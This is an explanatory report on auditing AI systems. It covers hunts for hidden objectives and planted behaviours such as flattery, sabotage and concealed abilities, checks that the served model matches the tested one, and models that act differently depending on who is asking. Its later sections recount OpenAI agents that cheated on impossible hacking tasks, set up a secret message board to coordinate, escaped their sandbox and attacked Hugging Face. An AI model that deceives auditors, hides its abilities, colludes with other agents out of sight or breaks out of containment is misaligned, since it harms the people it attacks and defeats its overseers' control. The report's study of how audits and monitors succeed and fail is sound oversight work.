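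*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one limited to API access. This is consistent with the case for deeper access, but the experiment was very small. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the team that failed may have been unlucky or less skilled.

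AI auditors can repeat the game many times because they start afresh on each run. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but pooling findings from many runs raised the rate to 42%. The most important tools were a search engine for the training data and software for interpreting the model's activations.

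Those two tools may have done much the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the earlier interpretation software helped only when its own training data included the fake Oxford documents, so using it may have been an indirect way to search for those documents. Their newer tool turns activations into ordinary sentences, and agents that used it sometimes found the objective without access to the training data. Some details in those sentences are made up, so an auditor needs other evidence before reporting them.

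Access to more data didn't always help, since agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything. The second group seemed to assume the fault came from the later stages and spent most of their searches there.

### Detection rates on planted behaviours

AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

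| Extra tool for the investigator | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Assisted prefilling | A second AI writes openings that the model must continue | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

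The best tools were all black-box. The last three were no better than ordinary conversation when the investigator had to operate them without help from a second AI. The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering made the audits worse because models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

The success rate depended about as much on how the researchers trained the model as on the tool. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

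Newer tools have done better on some of these models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with an improved form of honesty steering, but only on the easier models, those trained with descriptive documents. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. It reached 59% across all 56 models, barely above the best tool in the table. On a replica of the Marks model, it revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them.

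These rates measure only how often an auditor finds the real fault. Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a company would soon stop listening to an auditor who reported nine imaginary faults alongside each real one. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their add-on raises many false alarms. They tried it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to hide their abilities and that ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. The add-on described this kind of concealment in 33% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other faults. If an auditor already thought there was a 20% chance of concealment, one such response would raise it only to about 34%.

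A smaller test did include sound models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. With the help of an AI auditor, he classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured it. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and the human auditor was a co-author of the paper, so the result is little evidence of how well an outsider would do against a model that conceals its aims.

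### From planted faults to natural ones

Natural faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. In such tests, the investigator also knows that there is a fault to find.

Other differences make planted behaviours harder to find. AuditBench models were trained not to confess, which is not usually true of a model with an accidental fault. Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one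 of the other six may not have done a poor job.

When a fault arises naturally, the symptom can be obvious and the cause hard to find. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activations and found that it was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. They suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. Finding the cause took access to both the model's internals and its training data.

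Detection rates on planted faults are therefore useful for comparing tools, but an auditor shouldn't use them to estimate the miss rate when judging a clean report. They differed by nearly 30 points between two ways of planting and hiding the same behaviours, and nobody knows which of the two a natural fault would resemble. Failures are more informative than successes, because if a method misses a fault that the people who planted it can trigger at will, a clean report based on that method alone deserves little trust.

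### Arriving after training has ended

Most checks on training records work only if the developer fixed the data order before the run and saved checkpoints during it, because neither can be added later. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are also training data, so if engineers keep only the scores, the auditor can't see what the model did to earn them. Repeating part of the training to check the records also requires hardware similar to the developer's, which an auditor may not be able to get.

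The company can't share some records because they contain personal information or text under a restrictive licence. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the auditor only hashes (short fingerprints of each file) and run the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. This can confirm that a file is the one the developer used, but the auditor has to read some of the data to find out whether they are lawful or leave out a group of patients.

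Auditors have to take the developer's word for whatever they can't check. Brundage and colleagues accept this at their lower assurance levels, and METR had to do it when it judged Anthropic's account of its scan for incentives to seek power. The best remedy is to appoint the auditor before training begins and agree on which records to keep. An auditor who arrives later and can see only a sample of the logs should at least insist on choosing the sample.

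## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

An auditor may thoroughly test one version of a model while users get answers from a different version or setup. The company may have moved to a newer version, or it may serve a copy that stores the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). It may also have changed the standing instructions (the system prompt), the safety filter, the tools or the routing between models. Many of these changes are harmless, but any of them could invalidate the audit's conclusion.

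Providers can also switch models for reasons other than deliberate cheating. Under heavy load, for example, a provider might reroute requests to a less busy variant, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Even the right model can vary in how long it reasons before it answers, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) treats this as something to audit separately. Outside auditors usually see little of this. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), they typically get only the interface that users see, with no control over the sampling settings and no access to internal logs.

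### Comparing two sets of outputs

An auditor who sends the same prompt to the audited model and the live service will usually get different answers, even if the two are the same model, because language models generate text partly at random. Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and sent 100 queries to open models, both through commercial services and on their own machines. The outputs still never matched exactly, probably because different hardware and software do the arithmetic slightly differently. Asking a model for its name doesn't help much either, because the answer tends to include only its family and developer, and a system prompt can change it.

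Auditors therefore compare the two systems' distributions of answers. Let *P* be the distribution from a trusted reference copy and *Q* the distribution from the live service. The null hypothesis is that they are the same for every prompt *x* in the test:

$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

If the test rejects the hypothesis that the two systems are the same when it is true, the result is a false alarm. The auditor chooses the false alarm rate in advance, commonly 5%. When the systems differ and the test fails to reject the hypothesis, it has missed a fault. The test's power is the share of real differences it detects.

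Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built the test that later work usually starts from. It measures the distance between the two sets of replies as follows:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here *k* counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the systems are identical, replies from different systems should resemble each other as much as replies from the same system do, and *D* should be close to zero. To see how large *D* could get by chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* at least as large as the original, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

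Gao and colleagues simulated the test with 25 prompts and about 10 replies per prompt from each system. Its median power to detect compressed and watermarked versions of five models was 77.4%, so it would miss a typical change of this kind nearly a quarter of the time. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, and it detected a swap from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion-parameter version 75% of the time.

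The researchers then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Running a model at 16-bit precision is an accepted way to save computing power, so they counted a service as different only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision model and a 16-bit copy. Eleven of the 31 services failed, far more than the test's 1% false-alarm rate would produce. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services were in the study and all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider knew the results before publication.

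A failure didn't necessarily mean that a company had swapped the model. Every Perplexity service failed, and Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the main problem in the sample replies was that they varied too little, which a sampling setting could cause.

With enough replies, the test will also reject the null hypothesis over differences too small to matter. Cai and colleagues found that compressing Llama 3 70B to 8 bits lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 78.2% to 77.8%. An auditor's conclusions about the model's knowledge would probably still hold, but conclusions about rare safety failures might not, because a fault that affects 1 answer in 10,000 could become several times more common without noticeably changing an average score. A rejection is a reason to find out what changed and repeat the tests that the change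 might affect.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can save money by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which is much harder to detect than sending all of them. When Cai and colleagues mixed in 20% of replies from a compressed copy, Gao's test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises false alarms. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the compressed copy. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit copies, and it isn't clear why the results differ so much.

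Differences between honest providers also make substitution harder to detect, because providers use different, often undocumented, sampling settings and default prompts. An auditor who compares a service with only one reference setup will fail honest services, but if the auditor allows for every reasonable setup, a small amount of substitution can go undetected.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two. Its test scores each reply by how surprising the claimed model finds it:

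$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token *t*, *s* is how surprising the token was, *H* is the average surprise under the model's predictions at that point, and *σ*² is the variance. The test then adjusts the assumed temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most differences due to legitimate setups, which tend to shift the scores of all replies together. Individual replies from a substitute model still have unusual scores, so the test counts the replies that score above 3. The auditor sets the permitted number by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups.

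Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table gives the chance of detecting a substitute with 200 requests. "Short" means replies of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and "ordinary" means replies of up to 400 tokens with the provider's own settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Replies | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
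| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | Ordinary | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's platform | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ordinary | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller Gemma model | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller Gemma model | Ordinary | 95% | 100% | 100% |

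At a 10% substitution rate, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, and the chance of getting none is less than one in a billion, so the difficulty is in recognising them. In the third row, the test had no power to detect 10% substitution even with 400 requests, yet it usually detected the same previous release when another company served it. An auditor should most expect a substitute to be a sibling or an earlier release of the tested model, so the high detection rates for unrelated models are less reassuring than they look.

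The API-TAIL researchers also recalibrated two older tests, Gao's and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to allow for the same honest setups. The second test compares one reply per prompt from the service with many from a local copy. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, it measures how highly the local model ranks the words in the service's reply, and these ranks should be spread evenly if the models are the same. Neither test detected any of the main 10% mixtures with short replies. The researchers adapted both tests themselves, so the comparison may understate how well the tests can perform.

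The false-alarm rate is also limited in scope, because the 26 services did not include ten that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Those ten may be honest businesses, but an auditor would want to know about all three practices.

Two newer methods widen what an auditor can test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what fraction of requests goes to another model, using 16 models from ten families. *AgentProv* (2026) is designed for agents, which often act through software tools and write little prose. It compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions tested.

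All of these methods need a trustworthy reference. If a model's weights are public, the auditor can run a copy. Only the developer can run a copy of a closed model, so the auditor should collect a large sample of replies during the audit, keep the prompts secret, and later send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service with its own earlier outputs in this way. The comparison is reliable only if the original sample is good and came from the system the auditor tested.

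### Resellers and mistaken identity

The worst recent figures concern unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. An evaluator who uses one may publish safety results about a model they never tested.

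The researchers tested eight models from each of three popular resellers using LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

To measure LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues built three honest services and three dishonest ones. The tool wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and passed dishonest ones 5% of the time. For Gao's test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. If all 24 resold models had been genuine, a 3% false-alarm rate would have produced about one failure, so false alarms at that rate can't explain the 11 failures.

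The true error rates may be higher, though, because the dishonest services in the trial imitated substitutions that the tool had already reported, which would tend to favour it. Four of the 11 failures also matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it or show what the operator intended.

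An audit that only checks a model's identity can miss poor performance. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy there on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The cause is unknown, but it could be the settings, a shortened reply or a substitution that LLMmap missed.

### What attested evidence proves

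Statistical tests can only make substitution less likely. Attested evidence consists of records that hardware or cryptography protects so that changes can be detected. It gives stronger proof, but of narrower claims.

The simplest kind is a signed log, with an outside witness keeping a short fingerprint of each record. The log costs little to run, and it would help an auditor who had reason to worry about altered transcripts, as in the Hugging Face incident. But like the tamper-evident training logs, it can't reveal entries that were false when they were written.

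Secure hardware deals with part of that problem. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs inside. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to link an audit to the answers that users receive:

1. The company loads its encrypted weights and the auditor loads encrypted tests, so neither can read the other's material.
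2. The hardware runs the tests and publishes a signed result, with fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the test data.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the hardware checks that the weights have the same fingerprint. It returns the answer with a signature that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same type of processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). Newer GPUs have their own secure modes, which reduce performance much less. Cai and colleagues found that secure mode on an Nvidia H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model cut output by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. Cost is therefore a weak reason to refuse, at least for models that fit on one chip.

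Everyone who relies on the proof has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such hardware before. The signature doesn't show whether the tests were any good. The proof also doesn't cover filters or routing rules outside the sealed area, or requests that the company handles on other machines, so someone has to check signatures on ordinary traffic.

Another gap appears if the hardware can't hold the full model. Schnabl and colleagues' system lets a company audit a compressed copy, then serve the original with a signed statement that the copy was made from it. This proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves the same way. When Schnabl and colleagues tested this, the compressed model answered 51% of MMLU questions correctly, and the original, which also ran with a different context size, answered 59%.

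Cryptographic proofs of inference remove the need to trust a chipmaker. The provider attaches a short certificate to an answer, and anyone can use it to check that a particular model produced that answer from a given prompt. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the certificate typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as producing the answer. One system needs about 15 minutes per proof for a model of up to 13 billion parameters. Proofs might be practical for an auditor checking a few important answers, but no company could produce them for every customer.

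Anchuri and colleagues propose checking a small random part of the calculation instead. The provider first commits to the value of every neuron, so it cannot change them later. The checker picks one neuron in the output layer and recalculates its value from the neurons that feed into it, using the correct weights. The checker then does the same for one of those neurons, and continues back to the input. A mismatch at any step shows that the committed values did not come from the correct model. Starting from the output matters because the differences between models appeared mostly in the later layers, and checks of neurons picked at random often missed them.

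The check takes milliseconds and never failed to distinguish models that behaved very differently. Its guarantee is weaker than a full proof because it applies only to models whose outputs differ substantially, so it might miss a lightly compressed copy. It also reveals some of the model's internal values. Repeating the check makes it more likely to catch a wrong model. If one check had only a 5% chance of doing so, 59 checks would succeed 95% of the time, as long as the provider used the wrong model for all of them.

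### Genuine records can be incomplete

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades evidence by who could have falsified it. The lowest grade is an AI agent's own account of what it did. Above that are logs that the agent can't change but its provider can, then records that an outside witness protects against later edits. The top grade is for records made inside attested hardware, because the provider can't easily fabricate them in the first place.

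Even a top-grade record may cover only part of what happened. The paper describes a verification company that fingerprinted 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those had stopped at exactly the same size limit. These fingerprints were correct but covered only the beginning of each page, and signing them or producing them in secure hardware would not have changed that. Checking a page's length can also miss changes, since 294 of the 298 pages that changed between visits stayed exactly the same length.

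The same thing can easily happen in an AI audit. A company could supply signed, unaltered logs of every conversation on its website but leave out those that reached the model through other companies' apps. *Who Audits Whom* proposes that every important record include whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why. Auditors should treat a record without this information as evidence only about the part it covers. They also need a way to check the information, such as comparing the number of logged conversations with the number the company billed for.

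### Models that respond to who is asking

A company can serve exactly the model that the auditor tested, with a valid proof for each answer. The model may still behave differently for users than it did for the auditor if its answers depend on who is asking.

In *user awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the public. Each identity appeared as an email address and a short note about the user, placed where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would normally show them. The tasks didn't depend on who was asking. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard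 problem, grade an answer and respond to a borderline request. Each identity got about 100 items per task.

Claude's confidence that it would do what it had said was on average 1.4 percentage points lower for the well-known AI figures than for members of the public. Its confidence about hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so Claude seemed to be reacting to both the employer and the name.

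Some individuals had a much larger effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the public. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about her or anyone else named, and that the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

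They then tried her identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her than for ordinary users in 22 of the models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. A full repeat on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, produced similar average shifts but a different ranking of people. Askell came 45th, so an auditor can't assume that the names that affect one model will affect another.

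GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. An auditor who searches the reasoning for signs that a model recognised the user will therefore find fewer of them in most new models, even if those models still react to the user's identity.

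The study is good evidence that the effect exists, but it probably overstates how common it is. The researchers ran a pilot first and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect, using Claude models that had some of the largest effects. Tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether another model had cheated, showed no effect. Most of the measures were also models' statements about themselves. Outright refusals of borderline requests hardly changed on average, and none of the experiments showed a model hiding a dangerous ability from an auditor.

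An auditor can look for the same effect by repeating some tests under several identities, including ordinary customers. With 100 borderline requests per identity, the refusal rate varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so detecting a one-point change would take several thousand requests per identity. These tests also can't reveal a reaction to a clue that the auditor didn't think to vary.

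Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate problems before they happen. Real conversations can show whether test results still hold in ordinary use, but to learn how a model responds to a rare and dangerous request, an auditor has to make that request, and the model may detect that it is a test.

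## Auditing after deployment

An auditor's conclusion applies to a system in a particular setting, so a correct audit can become wrong when either one changes. If a company swaps the model, an auditor may notice by comparing outputs. But a model with unchanged weights can also start to fail because different people use it, the inputs change or the company connects it to new tools. Settings tend to change more often than anyone repeats the audit.

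### Why a correct conclusion expires

Suppose a legal chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 questions from lawyers and to 1 in 50 from the public, whose questions are vaguer. When the public asks 5% of the questions, the overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If the company opens the chatbot to everyone and the public's share rises to half, the failure rate rises to about 1%, even though the model hasn't changed.

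A system may start to receive a different kind of input, as when a tool built for typed forms is given photographs of handwritten ones. The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, a chatbot may answer a tax question correctly until the law changes, then keep giving the old answer. This is harder to spot because the questions look the same as before.

A model update can remove one fault and introduce another. New tools matter most for agents, because an error that used to produce a bad paragraph may now lead them to delete a file or send an email.

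Contact with other agents can change what an agent can do as much as new software can. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Any audit of one agent's abilities would have been out of date once the agents made contact.

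### When the thing being looked for becomes rarer

A test's alerts can become much less reliable even if the test works as before. For example, suppose a tool that flags abusive messages for a moderator to read has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of abusive messages, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of acceptable messages alone. An auditor examines it on a forum where 10% of messages are abusive, and the company then installs it on a forum where only 2% are.

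| Per 1,000 messages | First forum (10% abusive) | Second forum (2% abusive) |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 100 | 20 |
| Abusive messages flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Acceptable messages flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

With *p* for the share of abusive messages, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the last row comes from:

$$P(\text{abusive} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{Se \cdot p}{Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

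An auditor's estimate that about half the alerts were right would have been accurate for the first forum but much too high for the second. The second forum's moderator reads about seven flagged messages to find one abusive one, instead of about two, and may start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

The auditor can avoid part of this problem by reporting the tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the share of messages that were abusive at the time. Anyone can then redo the calculation for a new forum. This works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new forum, and they may not be. If the abuse there is mostly veiled insults, the tool will probably catch less than 80% of it.

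If they do carry over, the company can estimate the share of abusive messages from the share that the tool flags, *a*, without anyone reading them:

$$p = \frac{a - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

On the second forum, the alert rate *a* is 11.4%, which gives a share of abuse *p* of 2%. But a steady alert rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed. If the share of abuse on the first forum fell to 2% while the tool's specificity slipped to about 84%, the tool would still flag about 17% of messages, but only about 9% of its alerts would be right. To detect such a change, someone has to read a random sample of messages, including ones the tool did not flag.

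### Writing down what has to stay true

Brundage and colleagues propose validity conditions, which state in advance when an audit's conclusion no longer holds. A workable condition specifies something measurable, sets a limit, and makes someone responsible for checking it and telling the auditor. A condition such as "the company uses the system responsibly" would not work, because nobody could tell when it had failed.

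For the moderation tool, the auditor might require that at least 5% of messages be abusive, because below that level fewer than 30% of alerts are correct. Reading 500 random messages a month would measure a share near 5% to within about 2 percentage points. That is enough to notice a fall from 10% to 2%, but not from 6% to 5%.

An audit of an agent needs more conditions. They would cover the agent's weights, instructions and tools, how long it may work on a task, whether it can contact other agents, and whether the company's monitoring is switched on. If an auditor of OpenAI's test environment had made isolation between agents a condition, that condition would have failed by late May 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team at OpenAI had by then seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.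 The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks later. The condition would have helped only if the team had known about it and had a duty to report the failure.

### Reviews that an event sets off

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers do this work themselves, but an audit contract could require independent audits at the same times.

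The law also shows how a reporting trigger can fail. Each developer's framework describes how it decides that a modification is substantial, so a developer could set a high threshold. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use does not trigger the report. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI told METR it did not intend for production. SB 53 covers internal use separately, through summaries of risk assessments that large developers send to the state, normally every three months, whereas the attack took days.

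An incident is the most obvious trigger for an audit after deployment. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. The log is probably the more important half of the proposal, because without it an outsider can't tell whether the company investigated its most serious incidents or its least embarrassing ones.

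### Continuous monitoring

Automated monitoring can catch changes that happen between reviews, but each run can raise a false alarm. If an auditor repeats a test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. Cutting the weekly rate to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but the test then misses more small changes.

This problem is much worse when faults are rare. If 1 agent run in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, fewer than 1 in 1,000 alerts from a monitor with the moderation tool's accuracy would be correct. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, the monitor would raise more than 12 false alerts for each correct one.

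Someone then has to act on the correct alerts. Axios reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An auditor who checked only whether the monitor worked would have counted this alert as a success. A better check is to follow a sample of past alerts from the first signal to the decision and assess whether each decision was reasonable.

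The monitor also needs an audit. In one such audit, one employee each from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour, and they found several new weaknesses.

### What outsiders can see without the company's logs

Anyone with a customer account can send the same questions every week and check whether the answers have changed. Researchers can also collect complaints or ask users to donate their conversations, but people who volunteer conversations are rarely typical users, and none of these methods shows what happens inside the company.

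Victims of an incident have their own logs. Hugging Face detected the July attack and shut it down without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Its records showed more than 17,000 automated actions. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, had an internal alert on 19 July, found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July.

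An outsider without access to OpenAI's systems noticed the attack first. But Hugging Face's logs recorded only what the agents did on its servers, not what they were trying to achieve or the weeks of activity beforehand.

A lack of incident reports is also weak evidence that a system is safe. KQED points out that other developers may have had similar escapes without disclosing them. Mission Local mentions a case that became public only through journalism, when Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

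### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had been measuring its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. According to an estimate that METR cites, 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

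OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on 29 July, and METR published its findings on 26 August. This was an incident investigation rather than an audit in the strict sense, because METR did not judge OpenAI against stated criteria. It is still a useful example of an event-triggered review, because METR described the review's terms and limitations in unusual detail.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when they reported problems with the data. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

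The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the hacking exercises contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. These terms were somewhat better than those for METR's earlier review of OpenAI's safety experiments on its open model gpt-oss-120b (METR,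 2025). For that review, a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its whole post for OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the days after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios's summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

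Several questions about OpenAI's conduct were also off limits, including whether its safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, and whether its own investigation and repairs were adequate. METR could not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI addressed some of these questions in its report, finding, for instance, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods. But METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

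### How good the evidence was

METR worked mainly from the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their written reasoning. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR could ask for more data, but it had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

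The choice of transcripts greatly affected the investigators' findings. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample selected this way tends to make the intrusion look like the agents' main activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, METR might have published a seriously mistaken account in good faith.

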